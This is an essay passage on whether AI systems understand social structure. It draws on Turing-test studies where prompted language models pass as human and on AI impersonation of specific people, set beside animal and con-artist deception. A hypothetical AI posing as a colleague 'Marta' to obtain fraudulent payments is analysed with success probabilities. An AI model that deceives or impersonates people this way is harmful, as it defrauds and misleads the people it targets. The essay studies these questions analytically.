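In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) proposed a test that depends entirely on an interrogator's verdict. He replaced the question of whether machines can think with a game, because he thought that settling it by the ordinary use of the words would amount to taking an opinion poll. The interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman and tries to tell which is which, while the man pretends to be the woman. Turing asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's place. In the version most researchers now treat as standard, the interrogator talks to one person and one machine and has to pick the person.

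Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, ran this version with 126 undergraduates in San Diego and 158 people recruited online. Each interrogator chatted with a person and an AI system at the same time for up to five minutes. All the language models received background information and an instruction to convince the interrogator that they were human. In some games the instructions also described a persona, an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, was included to check that interrogators were paying attention. A later experiment with 205 online participants lasted 15 minutes and used GPT-5, because OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5.

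The table gives the percentage of games in which the interrogator took the AI system for the human. A system that nobody could tell from a person would score about 50%.

| System | Undergraduates, 5 minutes | Online participants, 5 minutes | Online participants, 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | – |
| GPT-5 with persona | – | – | 59% |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
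| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | – |
| Llama 3.1 without persona | 26% | 47% | – |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | – |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 17% |

Across both groups, interrogators chose GPT-4.5 over the real person in 73% of games when it had the persona and in 36% when it didn't. They still could not pick out the persona-prompted models when given three times as long.

In Jones and Bergen's Turing test study, interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. They cited linguistic style most often when explaining their verdicts. The most accurate interrogators typed something strange or tried a standard trick for overriding a model's instructions, but few people did either. Some judged ELIZA to be human because it didn't behave like the AI they knew, including one who thought an AI wouldn't be so rude. Jones and Bergen conclude that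 the test measures how well a speaker fits the interrogator's expectations of people and machines.

Jones and Bergen also argue that superficial tricks can't fully explain the result, because a model has to seem more human than a real person to win a game. This is only partly convincing, because an interrogator who judges by style can prefer a machine that has the expected style to a person who lacks it. The researchers themselves suggest that the human witnesses might have matched GPT-4.5 if they too had played an introverted 19-year-old.

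The persona is a good example of mimicry. Jones and Bergen had first tested five prompts and seven models and kept the combinations that performed best, so the winning systems sounded as they did because of how earlier judges had reacted. People worked out what would convince the audience, as they did in the frauds where they wrote the script and AI supplied the voice. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says that the models can appear human-like but may be less able to work out how to do so. A newer model might devise a successful persona by itself, which would be evidence that it can predict what strangers expect.

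### When the judge knows the person

The undergraduates were harder to fool than the online participants, perhaps because they could ask one another about campus life and the latest slang. Friends know much more about each other, and *Individual Turing Test* (Guo, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) directly compared friends and strangers as judges. The researchers used ten years of a volunteer's private messages to imitate the volunteer's answers to 60 questions, half about daily life and half about personal opinions. Judges saw the real answer mixed with several imitations and ranked them by how likely each was to come from the volunteer.

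Five strangers, who had read only a basic profile of a volunteer, ranked some imitations above the volunteer's real answers. Seven people who had been friends with the volunteer for at least three years put the real answers first most often. One imitation that beat the real answers among strangers came from a language model that looked up the volunteer's old messages but had no further training on them. Imitations of this kind did worst among friends. Training on the messages captured the volunteer's style, while looking them up helped with opinions, and systems that did both were the most convincing to friends. The results show that success with strangers can be a poor guide to success with friends, but Guo and colleagues had only one volunteer, few judges and a small language model, so the results don't show how well a current system could do.

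The *Personal Imitation Game* is a live version of this test. In *Who are you?*, Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) had an interrogator chat with two players under false names, the target and an impersonator. All three knew one another. They had ten minutes to plan a response to an imaginary emergency, and then the interrogator said which player was the target. In a first study without AI, with ten groups of three friends, the interrogators were right in 17 of 30 rounds. This is hardly better than guessing, so ten minutes of text is not a very demanding test of an impersonator, even when the judge is a friend.

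In the second study, an AI system running on Gemini 1.5 Pro, a language model since retired, impersonated the paper's lead author. Its instructions contained his personality scores, a description of his writing style and a 2,400-word autobiography, and it searched an archive of about 434,000 messages for passages relevant to the conversation. Twenty of his friends and colleagues, who had known him for more than six years on average, took part without knowing that one player was an AI.

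The AI first took the target's place, against a friend who was imitating the author. Interrogators chose the AI in 7 of 10 rounds. It then played against the author himself, and interrogators chose the author in 13 of 20. Neither result differs reliably from chance, since 20 tosses of a fair coin split 13 to 7 or more unevenly about a quarter of the time. If friends really recognise the author 65% of the time, an experiment would need about 90 rounds to have an 80% chance of detecting this. The figures therefore don't show that the AI imitates the author better than his friends do, or that his friends can't tell it from him. The author was also answering two chats at once when he played against the AI, which may have made his replies less typical of him.

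The interviews after the games are more informative than the scores. Some of the errors friends noticed were stylistic, and most of these came from overdoing the style. The AI used too many emojis and wrote "Yo bruh" three times in the same format. It also wrote "let's gooooo" early in the conversation, although the author tends to save it for the end. But style also made the AI convincing. Of the seven interrogators who took it for the author, five said they had relied on features of his writing.

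The AI also made errors about how the author acts. One friend said the author would have been more proactive. Another called the player incompetent and got no response, whereas the author would have pushed back. When the conversation turned to New Orleans, where the author and one of the interrogators had been for a bachelor party, the AI didn't take up the reference. Wellyanto and colleagues point out that the instructions told the model to stay on topic, which may have discouraged it from arguing. Its failure to push back is therefore only weak evidence that it didn't know how the author treats his friends.

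An observation from the system's development bears more directly on relationships. An early prototype using only WhatsApp messages, which were mostly with family, was polite and reserved, while one using only messages from the dating app Tinder was aggressively flirty. A person with an ordinary understanding of social roles adjusts their manner to the listener. These prototypes took their manner from whichever messages they retrieved, which looks like cue-following, although Wellyanto and colleagues report this as an impression, not an experimental result.

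Predicting what a particular person would choose is also difficult outside conversation. Peng and others, cited by Wellyanto and colleagues, built AI "twins" of people from more than 500 survey answers per person. Across 164 outcomes, the twins' responses had a correlation of only 0.20 with those of the real people, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

### What a pass supports

Passing as human with a stranger supports the claim that a system can meet general expectations of how people talk for 5 to 15 minutes, which is enough for many deceptions. It is little evidence that the system has a model of social structure, because the system and the stranger have no shared history, ranks or favours to return, and their conversation seldom depends on conversations between other people. The pass rate is also a poor measure of what a model has learned. GPT-4.5's score doubled when its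 instructions changed, although its training and whatever it had learned about human groups stayed the same. A low pass rate is no more conclusive. GPT-4o did about as well as ELIZA, but this doesn't show that the two contain equally little information about people.

Fooling a judge who knows the person being imitated can support a stronger claim if the judge uses that knowledge. The Personal Imitation Game limits this by giving the players a topic, partly to prevent questions such as what the interrogator gave the target for a birthday. With freer questioning, a pass would show that the system has detailed information about one person and can use it at the right moment. Some of that could still be retrieval, since repeating an opinion of big cities from the person's archive takes little more than the lookup Block's machine performs. An apt reaction to a situation the archive doesn't cover,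 such as a new insult from an old friend, would be better evidence that the system represents how the person acts.

Even that would be evidence about one person and perhaps a few of their relationships. An AI that posed as Marta could get her jokes and impatience right, and convince Tom, who has worked with her for years, without representing whether she has the authority to order a €40,000 payment.

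## Whether exploiting trust requires understanding people

Some deceivers succeed because they understand their victims well, while others don't understand them at all. People who say that an AI system "only" exploits trust usually mean that it is the second kind. How much a deceiver has to represent about its victim depends on the kind of deception. The differences are easiest to see in animals, because biologists can vary the signals and record how the victims respond.

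### Deception by fixed rules

Male fireflies flash to find a mate, and females of the same species flash back. The timing of the flashes identifies the species. Nelson (2014), in *Evolutionary implications of deception in mimicry and masquerade*, describes how females of several *Photuris* species copy the flash timing of females in other genera, then eat the males that come. Males still gain on average by responding, because real females are more common than mimics.

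A female *Photuris* firefly could lure prey with a short list of rules, each linking a male's flash pattern to a reply. She would not have to represent what the male is looking for. The rules could have arisen by trial and error over many generations, as females whose replies attracted prey ate more and left more offspring. Bolas spiders use an even simpler method. They give off a chemical that resembles the scent of female moths, and male moths fly towards it.

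Fixed mimicry can even get a deceiver into a society. Weaver ants tell nestmates from intruders mainly by smell. The jumping spider *Cosmophasis bitaeniata* eats the ants' larvae and takes on that colony's smell, so it can walk around the nest and steal more larvae. It doesn't need to represent the colony's queen, workers or division of labour to do this.

### Deception by trial and error

Jumping spiders of the genus *Portia* hunt other spiders in those spiders' own webs. The owner of a web senses prey through vibrations in the silk, so *Portia* plucks the silk to lure the owner within reach. For some prey species it has an innate plucking routine. For others, Jackson and Wilcox (1993) showed in *Spider flexibly chooses aggressive mimicry signals for different prey* that it makes many different signals, then narrows them down to the ones that get a response. Jackson and Nelson (2011), in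 *Reliance on trial and error signal derivation by Portia africana*, found the same method in another *Portia* species and called it "generate-and-test".

This method needs no model of the victim. If one signal in ten draws the victim closer, a spider that picks signals at random has an 88% chance of finding one within 20 tries (1 − 0.9²⁰). It only has to notice whether the victim moved and repeat what worked. But mistakes are dangerous because the victim may attack. In *How Snakes, Spiders, and Other Predators Fool Their Prey* (de Seve, 2017), the zoologist Fiona Cross says that *Portia* uses a calming technique on larger spiders to stop them from charging out.

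*Portia* can also plan. In an experiment described by Cross, Carvell and colleagues (2020) in *Arthropod Intelligence?*, spiders looked out from a tower at two displays, one with lures made from prey and one with pieces of leaf. To reach the prey, they had to climb down and first walk away from it, and the experimenters removed the lures once the spiders had left the tower. None of the spiders had seen the apparatus before, but 251 chose the correct path and only 15 the wrong one. Cross and colleagues conclude that *Portia* relies on an internal representation. The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguishes between creatures that inherit their solutions, those that learn them by acting, and those that work them out before acting, and Cross and colleagues argue that *Portia* belongs in the third group. But the experiment tested whether the spiders represent where the prey is, which they could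 do without representing what the prey perceives or expects.

Fork-tailed drongos, African birds that steal food from other species, deceive the same victims repeatedly. Flower, Gribble and Ridley studied 64 of them in the Kalahari Desert (*Deception by Flexible Alarm Mimicry in an African Bird*, 2014). Drongos follow meerkats and birds called pied babblers, and give genuine alarm calls when a predator approaches. When one of these animals finds a large piece of food, a drongo may give a false alarm and take the food while its owner runs for cover. Stolen food makes up 23% of the drongos' diet by weight.

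Each drongo has between 9 and 32 alarm calls, many of them copied from other species. To find out why variety matters, Flower and colleagues played three alarms, 20 minutes apart, to each of 22 babblers. The babblers went back to feeding sooner after the third alarm if all three were the same, but stayed away as long as before if the third was different. Wild drongos take advantage of this, changing their call in about 74% of 151 repeated attempts on the same target. They were more likely to change it after a failure, and those that did were more likely to get the food than those that repeated it. Both results only just reached statistical significance.

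A simple rule of keeping a call that worked and replacing one that failed would produce the same pattern. The drongo would need to remember its last call and the outcome, but not to represent that the babbler had stopped believing the alarm. Some researchers treat such flexible deception as evidence of something like theory of mind. Flower and colleagues point out that different species can arrive at similar behaviour through different mechanisms. Flower told National Geographic (2014) that research into how drongos deceive could show that simple mechanisms are enough.

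A simple rule would be enough to explain the drongos' behaviour, but that doesn't prove they use one. Mikhalevich, Powell and Logan (2017), in *Is behavioural flexibility evidence of cognitive complexity?*, argue that biologists should not automatically prefer the simpler of two explanations that fit the behaviour equally well. The drongo experiments therefore don't settle what the birds represent. They do show that we can explain how a deceiver responds to a victim's growing distrust without assuming that it understands distrust.

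The babblers' side of the exchange explains why the deception can last. If *p* is the share of alarms that are genuine, *L* the loss from ignoring a genuine alarm and *c* the loss from fleeing a false one, fleeing pays when

p × L > (1 − p) × c

If a babbler loses 1,000 units when a predator attacks and 10 when a meal is stolen, it does better by fleeing at every alarm, even if it repeatedly loses food, as long as at least about one alarm in a hundred is genuine.

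### Manipulation and mind-reading

The biologists Richard Dawkins and John Krebs generalised from cases like these in *Animal Signals: Information or Manipulation?* (1978). They described a signal as a way for one animal to use another's muscles, whereas many biologists had thought of signals as a way of sharing information to the benefit of both sides. When a male cricket sings, for example, a female walks to his burrow, so he doesn't have to drag her there. On this view, natural selection favours signals that produce responses that benefit the sender, whether or not the signals are accurate or the sender understands why they work.

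In 1984 Krebs and Dawkins revised their earlier account in *Animal Signals: Mind-Reading and Manipulation*. Receivers also gain by predicting what others will do, as when an animal reacts to bared teeth. They called this mind-reading, but they meant prediction from observable cues, which doesn't require theory of mind. Senders can exploit the prediction by producing the cue, and receivers that resist this manipulation then do better.

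In this pairing, the victim is the one who predicts. A babbler can be deceived because it has learned or inherited a useful association between alarm calls and predators. Jackson and Cross (2013), in *A cognitive perspective on aggressive mimicry*, make a similar point about predators like *Portia*, whose signals work through the prey's own perceptual system. A cloned voice likewise relies on what Tom already knows about Marta. However, Dawkins and Krebs's account also allows the sender to understand the receiver, since working out how the receiver will react is another way to find a signal that succeeds.

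### What a con artist has to know

Human con artists often understand the people they exploit. The linguist David Maurer interviewed professional swindlers for *The Big Con* (1940). In the schemes he described, one swindler befriended a wealthy traveller and introduced him to a second, who claimed to have inside information on races or shares. They took the victim to a fake betting shop or brokerage full of accomplices, let him win a little, and sent him home to fetch more money.

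To plan such a scheme, the swindlers had to know that a businessman would accept an introduction from someone of his own standing. They had to give each accomplice a role that fitted the others, and to foresee whom the victim might consult before he handed over his savings. The sociologist Erving Goffman, in *On Cooling the Mark Out* (1952), described how one swindler might stay behind after the theft to console the victim, so that he would accept the loss quietly and not go to the police. This takes some idea of how the loss affects the victim's standing in his own eyes and other people's.

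Not everyone involved needs this knowledge. An accomplice who pretends to place bets can just follow instructions, like the fake lawyer with the script in the New York case.

### Understanding without concern

Psychopathy is a set of personality traits that includes manipulativeness, a lack of remorse and impulsive behaviour. It is relevant here because people with psychopathy may be able to work out what others think without habitually doing so or caring about them. In their review *Cognitive Empathy in Subtypes of Antisocial Individuals*, Chang, Tillem and colleagues (2021) conclude that people with psychopathy can usually take another person's perspective when a task requires it, but tend not to do so spontaneously. They suggest that this is why people with psychopathy can manipulate a victim and still have trouble with everyday social life. This explanation is their interpretation, since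 the experiments they review did not observe anyone carrying out a con.

The main experiment on spontaneous perspective-taking is *Psychopaths fail to automatically take the perspective of others* (Drayton, Santos and Baskin-Sommers, 2018). Male prisoners in the United States looked at pictures of a room with dots on the walls and a human avatar facing one way. The prisoners could always see all the dots, but in some pictures some or all of them were behind the avatar. On some trials the prisoners reported how many dots the avatar could see, which required deliberately taking its perspective. On others they reported how many they could see themselves.

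People are generally slower to report how many objects they see when an avatar sees a different number. Many psychologists infer that people take in the avatar's view automatically, even though it hinders them. Prisoners who scored higher on psychopathy showed less of this slowdown, but they did about as well as the others when asked to report the avatar's view. Drayton and colleagues also found that prisoners with less of a slowdown tended to have more assault charges.

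Psychologists disagree about what the slowdown measures. In *Does altercentric interference rely on mentalizing?*, Marshall, Gollwitzer and Santos (2018) had 49 people mark on a line how many squares they saw in a picture that contained either a man or an arrow. The arrow distorted their answers as much as the man did, although an arrow can't see. Marshall and colleagues still think that people take the man's perspective and that the arrow only directs their attention. In *Visual perspective taking is not automatic in a simplified Dot task*, Rubio-Fernandez, Long and colleagues (2022) tested children and adults in India and found no automatic perspective-taking. They attribute the earlier results to the usual task's demands on memory and on switching between perspectives. If the slowdown comes from attention, Drayton's prisoners may just have been harder to distract.

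Researchers also dispute the claim that deliberate perspective-taking is intact in psychopathy. *Psychopathic traits and theory of mind task performance* (Song, Jones and colleagues, 2023) combined 42 studies with 7,463 participants and found that people with stronger psychopathic traits did slightly worse on theory-of-mind tasks. The correlation was −0.126, so these traits account for less than 2% of the variation in scores. In prisons and psychiatric institutions the correlation was −0.107 and not statistically significant, but it did not differ reliably from the figure for the general population. *Psychopathic meanness is associated with fewer over-mentalizing errors* (Gillespie and Abu-Akel) tested 92 adults, mostly young women, and found that those who scored higher on callousness were better at judging what characters in a film were thinking. On balance, psychopathy seems to go with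 a small impairment at most, leaving most people with these traits well able to work out what a victim believes.

Researchers agree more that people with psychopathy have less concern for others. In *Feeling, caring, knowing*, boys with psychopathic tendencies reported caring less about the victims of aggression than other boys did, including boys with autism. It is less clear what happens when people with psychopathy try to empathise. In *An fMRI study of affective perspective taking in individuals with psychopathy*, Decety, Chen and colleagues (2013) scanned the brains of 121 male prisoners and concluded that imagining another person in pain does not evoke empathy in people with psychopathy. Chang and colleagues describe a study by Meffert and others in which people with psychopathy, when told to imagine the other person's feelings, had brain responses close to those of the comparison group.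 Whichever finding is right, someone can accurately predict another person's reactions and use the prediction against them, so evidence that an AI system exploits people is not evidence that it fails to understand them.

### Deceiving a group that compares notes

Some deceptions seem to require understanding. Suppose the system posing as Marta spends a month in the company chat making requests. It tells Tom that the finance director has approved a payment to a supplier. Tom has lunch with the director on Thursdays, so the story has to hold up if they discuss it. If the system has told a colleague in the warehouse that the same supplier went bankrupt, the deception could also fail if that colleague talks to Tom.

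The argument that such a deceiver needs more than cues has three premises and a conclusion:

1. To deceive a stranger once, a deceiver needs only a signal that triggers trust, because the stranger has nothing to compare it with.
2. In a group whose members compare notes, whether a signal works on one member depends on what the others know and whom they talk to.
3. A failed attempt can put the whole group on guard, which limits how much a deceiver can learn by trial and error.
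4. Therefore, a deceiver that lasts in such a group will usually have to predict who will believe what and who will tell whom, and for that it must represent part of the group's social structure.

The second premise excludes the spider in the ants' nest. Each ant checks the spider's smell, and the spider passes every time, so the number of ants makes no difference. The third premise excludes the drongos, whose victims do better by responding even after many false alarms. A company that discovers one fraudulent payment has no such reason to keep trusting the sender. Flower and colleagues note that victims able to recognise individual drongos could judge a caller by its reputation, whatever call it used. They expect such recognition to favour deceivers that can disguise their identity.

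A simple calculation shows how much the third premise matters. Let *s* be the chance that an attempt works and *r* the chance that a failed attempt exposes the deceiver. If the deceiver can try again after every failure that goes unreported, its chance of succeeding before exposure is

s ÷ [s + (1 − s) × r]

Suppose the false Marta has to succeed at five different requests, each of which needs a new approach.

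| How the deceiver chooses | Chance that an attempt works | Chance that a failure exposes it | Chance of completing all five requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random, and nobody reports failures | 10% | 0% | 100% |
| At random, in a group that rarely talks | 10% | 1% | 65% |
| At random, in a group that compares notes | 10% | 50% | 0.02% |
| With a good model, in a group that compares notes | 90% | 50% | 76% |

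Trial and error works very well until people start to report failed attempts. After that, a deceiver that chooses at random succeeds about once in 5,000 tries, while one that can predict people's reactions usually succeeds.

A deceiver who approaches many groups can succeed with some of them by luck. If 10,000 impostors choose at random in 10,000 companies, about two will complete all five requests. Someone who hears only about those two will think the impostors understood their victims. A long-running deception is therefore good evidence of understanding only if we know roughly how many similar attempts failed.

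Trial and error might also produce a set of rules good enough to replace a model, but the rules would have to cover a very large number of situations. If each of ten colleagues either has or hasn't heard a particular story, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible situations. With three stories there are 2³⁰, or about a billion. A record of who has heard what needs only 30 entries to distinguish all of them. Rules that ignore most of the differences may still be good enough in a group where little depends on who knows what. In other groups, a deceiver that keeps succeeding has probably acquired something like the record. An AI system could do this through trial and error if, for instance, developers trained it on a very large number of practice conversations, where a failed deception puts nobody on guard.

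## What understanding a social structure consists in

Understanding a social structure involves several kinds of knowledge, and a person or a machine can have some without the others. A deceiver that keeps a record of who has heard which story knows something about its victims' minds, but it may not know who would take whose side in a quarrel, or whose signature releases a payment.

### Four kinds of social knowledge

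Suppose Nina joins Tom and Marta's company as a temporary assistant. After a week she knows her colleagues as *individuals*. She can tell their voices apart, and she knows Tom ignores email and Marta arrives at eight. She is worse at judging their *mental states*. When a payment to a supplier bounces during Tom's lunch break, she doesn't realize that he still thinks the supplier has been paid.

A month later Nina can usually tell what Tom believes and what Marta wants, but she knows little about *third-party relations*, the ties between other people. Years ago Marta covered for Tom after he made a serious mistake, and he has taken her side ever since. Once Nina learns this, she can predict that he will back Marta in the next budget meeting. She may still know nothing about *roles and institutions*, such as the rule that payments above €50,000 need the signature of Helen, the finance director,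 regardless of what Tom owes Marta.

People don't have to learn these things in that order. An auditor who has read the company's rules knows what Helen may sign before meeting anyone who works there.

Roles and institutions depend on people accepting them. Searle, in *Human Social Reality and Language*, describes them with the formula "X counts as Y in context C". A knife cuts because of its shape, but a twenty-euro note buys lunch only because people accept that the paper (X) counts as money (Y) in the euro area (C). Searle calls a function that depends on this kind of acceptance a *status function*. The formula can apply to its own results. In his example, certain noises count as an English sentence, the sentence as a promise, the promise as a contract, and the contract as a marriage. At Tom's company, Helen's typed name counts as her signature, her signature on an invoice counts as approval,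 and the approval counts as an instruction to pay. Each step depends on the context, so her name on a birthday card doesn't count as approval of a payment.

Status functions bring rights and duties, which give people reasons to act that don't depend on what they want. Tom has to pay an approved invoice even if he can't stand the supplier, so an observer who knew only his likes and dislikes would sometimes wrongly predict what he will do.

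The formula has exceptions. Smith and Searle, in *The Construction of Social Reality*, debate cases such as money that exists only as a bank record and so has no physical X. Searle also allows that a group can create a boss without any rule, by agreeing to decide nothing until she arrives. The auditor on the train would not identify her as the boss, because no rulebook mentions her.

*The Institutional Stance* (Jara-Ettinger and Dunham, 2025) argues that people have a second intuitive theory, separate from theory of mind, which explains behaviour by roles and their rules instead of by hidden mental states. For example, nobody concludes that a cleaner who empties the bins must enjoy it, but if an accountant emptied them, her colleagues would wonder about her motives. Bownds (2025) describes this way of explaining behaviour as an inherited ability.

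A role also determines what its holder can do. *Institutional Actors*, by Noyes, Keil and Dunham, gives the examples of signing an executive order and officiating at a wedding. If Nina types Helen's name on an invoice, the letters are the same as if Helen had typed them, but the invoice hasn't been approved. Similarly, the AI system that posed as Marta could make Tom believe that she had asked for a payment, but this didn't give the request her authority.

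### What baboons know about one another's rank

Searle thinks institutions require language, so baboons have none in his sense. But they have ranks and families, so they are useful for studying knowledge of third-party relations separately from knowledge of institutions. Frith, in *Who's Who on the Savannah*, describes a troop of about 80 in Botswana. A female ranks just below her mother, younger sisters rank above older ones, and whole families rank above or below each other. Two sisters can trade places without affecting other families, but when females from different families trade places, their relatives move up or down with them.

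In *Hierarchical classification by rank and kinship in baboons*, Bergman, Beehner and colleagues (2003) tested whether the baboons know this. They recorded the calls of 19 females and simulated fights by playing one female's threat-grunt followed by another's scream from a hidden loudspeaker. Each listener heard three kinds of fight on separate days, and the researchers measured how long she looked towards the sound. A longer look suggests that she found the fight more surprising or important.

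| Simulated fight | Average looking time |
|---|---|
| A higher-ranking female threatens a lower-ranking one | 1.4 seconds |
| Ranks reversed within a family | 2.0 seconds |
| Ranks reversed between families | 4.2 seconds |

Bergman and colleagues conclude that baboons classify others by individual rank and by family at the same time. The listeners were reacting to fights between other animals, so their own rank can't explain the difference in their responses.

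Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli (2008), in *Darwin's mistake*, accept that baboons represent rank and kinship, but not that they represent a hierarchy of families. The baboons may simply have learned that rank reversals between unrelated females lead to more trouble. Penn and colleagues also note that listeners reacted as strongly when the two females were close in rank as when they were far apart. An animal that represented the whole hierarchy should be more surprised when a female near the bottom threatens one near the top.

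A later experiment with vervet monkeys supports the more modest conclusion that monkeys know the ranks of others. Borgeaud, van de Waal and Bshary (2013), in *Third-Party Ranks Knowledge in Wild Vervet Monkeys (Chlorocebus aethiops pygerythrus)*, played simulated fights to 16 females, always using callers two ranks apart. The monkeys looked for 4.25 seconds on average when the lower-ranking female seemed to be the attacker and for 2.61 seconds when the higher-ranking one did. Looking time was unrelated to the screamer's rank, which counts against the simpler explanation that monkeys just pay attention when a high-ranking female screams because that is rare. The researchers didn't know the monkeys' family trees, so they couldn't test whether vervets group ranks by family.

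The baboons seem to have this knowledge with little or no theory of mind. Dorothy Cheney and Robert Seyfarth, who led the research in Botswana, told Frith that they had found no evidence that callers take account of what their listeners know. A false-belief task would therefore be a poor measure of what a baboon knows about its troop, and the same could be true of an AI system.

Knowledge of third-party relations can also be incomplete. Penn and colleagues describe an experiment in which male fish watched rivals fight in pairs. The results implied the order A, B, C, D, E, and the fish then preferred to stay near D rather than B, although they had never seen those two fight each other. The fish were choosing which rival to avoid. A full structural model would also let them predict how any two rivals would behave towards each other, and nobody has shown that a fish can do this from what it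 saw.

### The network people see and the network they have

Companies have a formal hierarchy of job titles and reporting lines, and an informal one that develops from how people treat each other. *Status Hierarchies in Language Models* (Barkett, 2026) reviews research showing that informal ranks can begin to form within minutes, and that group members tend to agree on who ranks where.

Krackhardt and Hanson (1993), in *Informal Networks*, found that managers could describe the informal links among the five or six people closest to them but were usually wrong about everyone else's. The chief executive of one computer company thought the head of his most important division was at the centre of its trust network, but a staff survey put him at the edge. The division head regularly told people they were stupid, and he saw almost no trust among his staff.

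David Krackhardt had introduced a way to measure such errors in 1987, which he called *cognitive social structures*. Everyone in a group answers the same question about every pair of members, for example whether Tom goes to Marta for advice. The answers fill a table with three dimensions:

R(i, j, k) = 1 if person k believes that i goes to j for advice, and 0 otherwise

All the answers from one person k make up that person's picture of the network. To find out how accurate the picture is, researchers need an "actual" network to compare it with. Kilduff and Krackhardt, in *Interpersonal Networks in Organizations*, define it by agreement between the two people concerned:

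A(i, j) = R(i, j, i) × R(i, j, j)

Tom's tie to Marta counts as real only if both of them say that he asks her. The actual network still consists of people's opinions, but the opinions about each tie come from the two people best placed to know.

Five colleagues can have 5 × 4 = 20 advice ties, because Tom may ask Marta for advice without Marta asking him. Suppose that Marta and Omar report to Helen, and that Tom and Nina report to Omar. Nearly everyone asks Marta, who has been there longest, but someone who knows only the organisation chart might assume that everyone asks their boss. An observer who has watched the office for some months knows who asks whom in most cases.

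| Tie | Actual network | Chart-follower | Observer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omar asks Helen | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Omar asks Marta | Yes | No | Yes |
| Tom asks Marta | Yes | No | Yes |
| Nina asks Marta | Yes | No | Yes |
| Nina asks Tom | Yes | No | Yes |
| Helen asks Marta | Yes | No | No |
| Tom asks Omar | No | Yes | Yes |
| Marta asks Helen | No | Yes | No |
| Nina asks Omar | No | Yes | No |
| The other 11 ties | No | No | No |

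A simple overlap score, known as Jaccard similarity, divides the number of ties that appear in both networks by the number that appear in at least one:

- chart-follower: 1 ÷ 9 = 0.11
- observer: 5 ÷ 7 = 0.71

Counting correct answers would make the chart-follower look much better, with 12 out of 20. But because most of the possible ties don't exist, someone who said that nobody asks anybody for advice would get 14 right and still have an overlap score of 0.

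An impostor who relied on the chart might pose as Omar, Tom's boss, and miss that Tom turns to Marta when he is unsure. The advice network shows Marta's central position but not who may approve a payment.

In *Assessing the Political Landscape* (1990), Krackhardt used his method at a computer firm with 36 employees. People who saw the advice network more accurately had a reputation among colleagues for being more powerful, even after he accounted for formal rank and position in the network. Accuracy about friendships was unrelated to power.

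Krackhardt's study can't show whether accurate knowledge leads to power or power gives people better access to information. In *Early insight into social network structure predicts climbing the social ladder*, Aslarus, Son and colleagues (2025) followed 187 first-year university students who arrived without existing friendships. In the autumn, 100 of them judged which pairs of other students were friends. Those whose answers reflected the broad communities in the network tended to gain influence (being well connected to well-connected people) by spring. Knowing exactly who was friends with whom didn't predict this once the researchers accounted for extroversion and number of friends. But by spring, the most influential students had the most accurate knowledge of specific friendships. The order of events suggests that a rough picture of the groups helps people gain influence, although another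 trait could have produced both.

High formal rank may have the opposite effect. Labianca (2013) cites a study by Casciaro in which people in higher positions had a less accurate picture of both the advice and friendship networks. Labianca also cites work by Simpson and others, who found that powerful people made more errors when learning who influences whom. Labianca attributes this to powerful people putting less effort into such thinking. The results are compatible with Krackhardt's, because he measured a reputation for power and took formal rank into account.

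### A causal model that generalises

Suppose an AI system scored 0.9 on the company's advice network and knew every payment rule. Whether it would understand the company depends on what understanding requires, which philosophers and social scientists disagree about. One view is that understanding requires an internal model of what depends on what, which still predicts correctly when something changes. This is close to the definition adopted earlier, which requires a structural model.

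The best argument for this account is that a causal model explains success in situations nobody has practised. Suppose Marta moves to another department. Suppliers call her because of her job, so they will start calling her successor. But Tom listens to her because of an old favour, so he will probably keep listening to her. The two cases can't be told apart from a list of who contacts whom, because it doesn't include the reasons. Penn and colleagues regard such reasoning about hidden causes as typical of humans and find no compelling evidence of it in other animals.

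The main objection is that this account is too strict, because if understanding requires an accurate general model, few people understand their own workplace. The chief executive in Krackhardt and Hanson's example had built a successful company over 15 years while misjudging who trusted whom. A defender can answer that understanding comes in degrees, and that the chief executive understood his customers better than his staff.

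On this account, an AI system without such a model doesn't understand the company, even if it handles the office well, seems to have sensible beliefs and is a full member of the group. Its habits happen to fit the present arrangements, so it should start making mistakes after a reorganisation. If it made none, this would suggest it had a model after all, provided researchers could rule out surface rules.

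### Practical ability

The philosopher Gilbert Ryle distinguished knowing that something is the case from knowing how to do something. On an account that follows Ryle, Nina understands the office when she can get things done there, for example by delivering bad news to Helen without making an enemy of Omar, even if she can't explain how she does it.

Ryle argued in *The Concept of Mind* (1949) that people must be able to do some things intelligently without first consulting a theory. Consulting a theory is itself something people do well or badly, and if doing it well required consulting a further theory, nobody could ever begin.

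Critics reply that the same ability can come from very different processes. Block's imaginary machine holds a sensible conversation by searching a list, and a drongo could deceive babblers by changing its call after each failure. A distinction that Keller and Eisenmann take from the vision scientist David Marr helps explain the disagreement. Marr separated the problem a system solves from the procedure it uses and from the physical material that carries out the procedure. The ability account concerns whether a system solves the problem, while the causal-model account also concerns the procedure, so two people can agree on all the facts about a system and disagree about whether it understands.

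The ability account would count against an AI that has an accurate model, recognisable beliefs and a place in the group, but acts badly. Such a system might know a lot about the office but not how to work there. For example, it might correctly explain that Omar takes offence when people go over his head, then send his team's complaint straight to Helen. This could happen with a language model, because answering questions about an office and acting in it as an agent are different tasks.

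### Being usefully interpretable as having beliefs

According to Dennett, a system really has beliefs if others can reliably predict a wide range of its behaviour by treating it as a rational agent. He called this way of predicting the *intentional stance*. A chess player uses it against a computer when she predicts its moves by assuming that the program wants to win and has noticed the threat to its queen. On this view, an AI system would understand that Helen approves large payments if people could predict its actions well by assuming that it believes she does.

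This account has the advantage of describing how people already judge one another. Tom has never examined Marta's brain, but he doesn't doubt that she knows who the suppliers are. Dennett also argued that the intentional stance reveals real patterns. He imagined Martians who could predict every physical movement of a stockbroker placing an order. They would miss something true about the market unless they also saw that many other movements would have placed the same order.

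The usual objection is that the account is too broad, because we could also easily predict Block's unbuildable machine by treating it as having beliefs. This matters more to philosophers who want a definition that holds in every possible world than to people judging actual systems.

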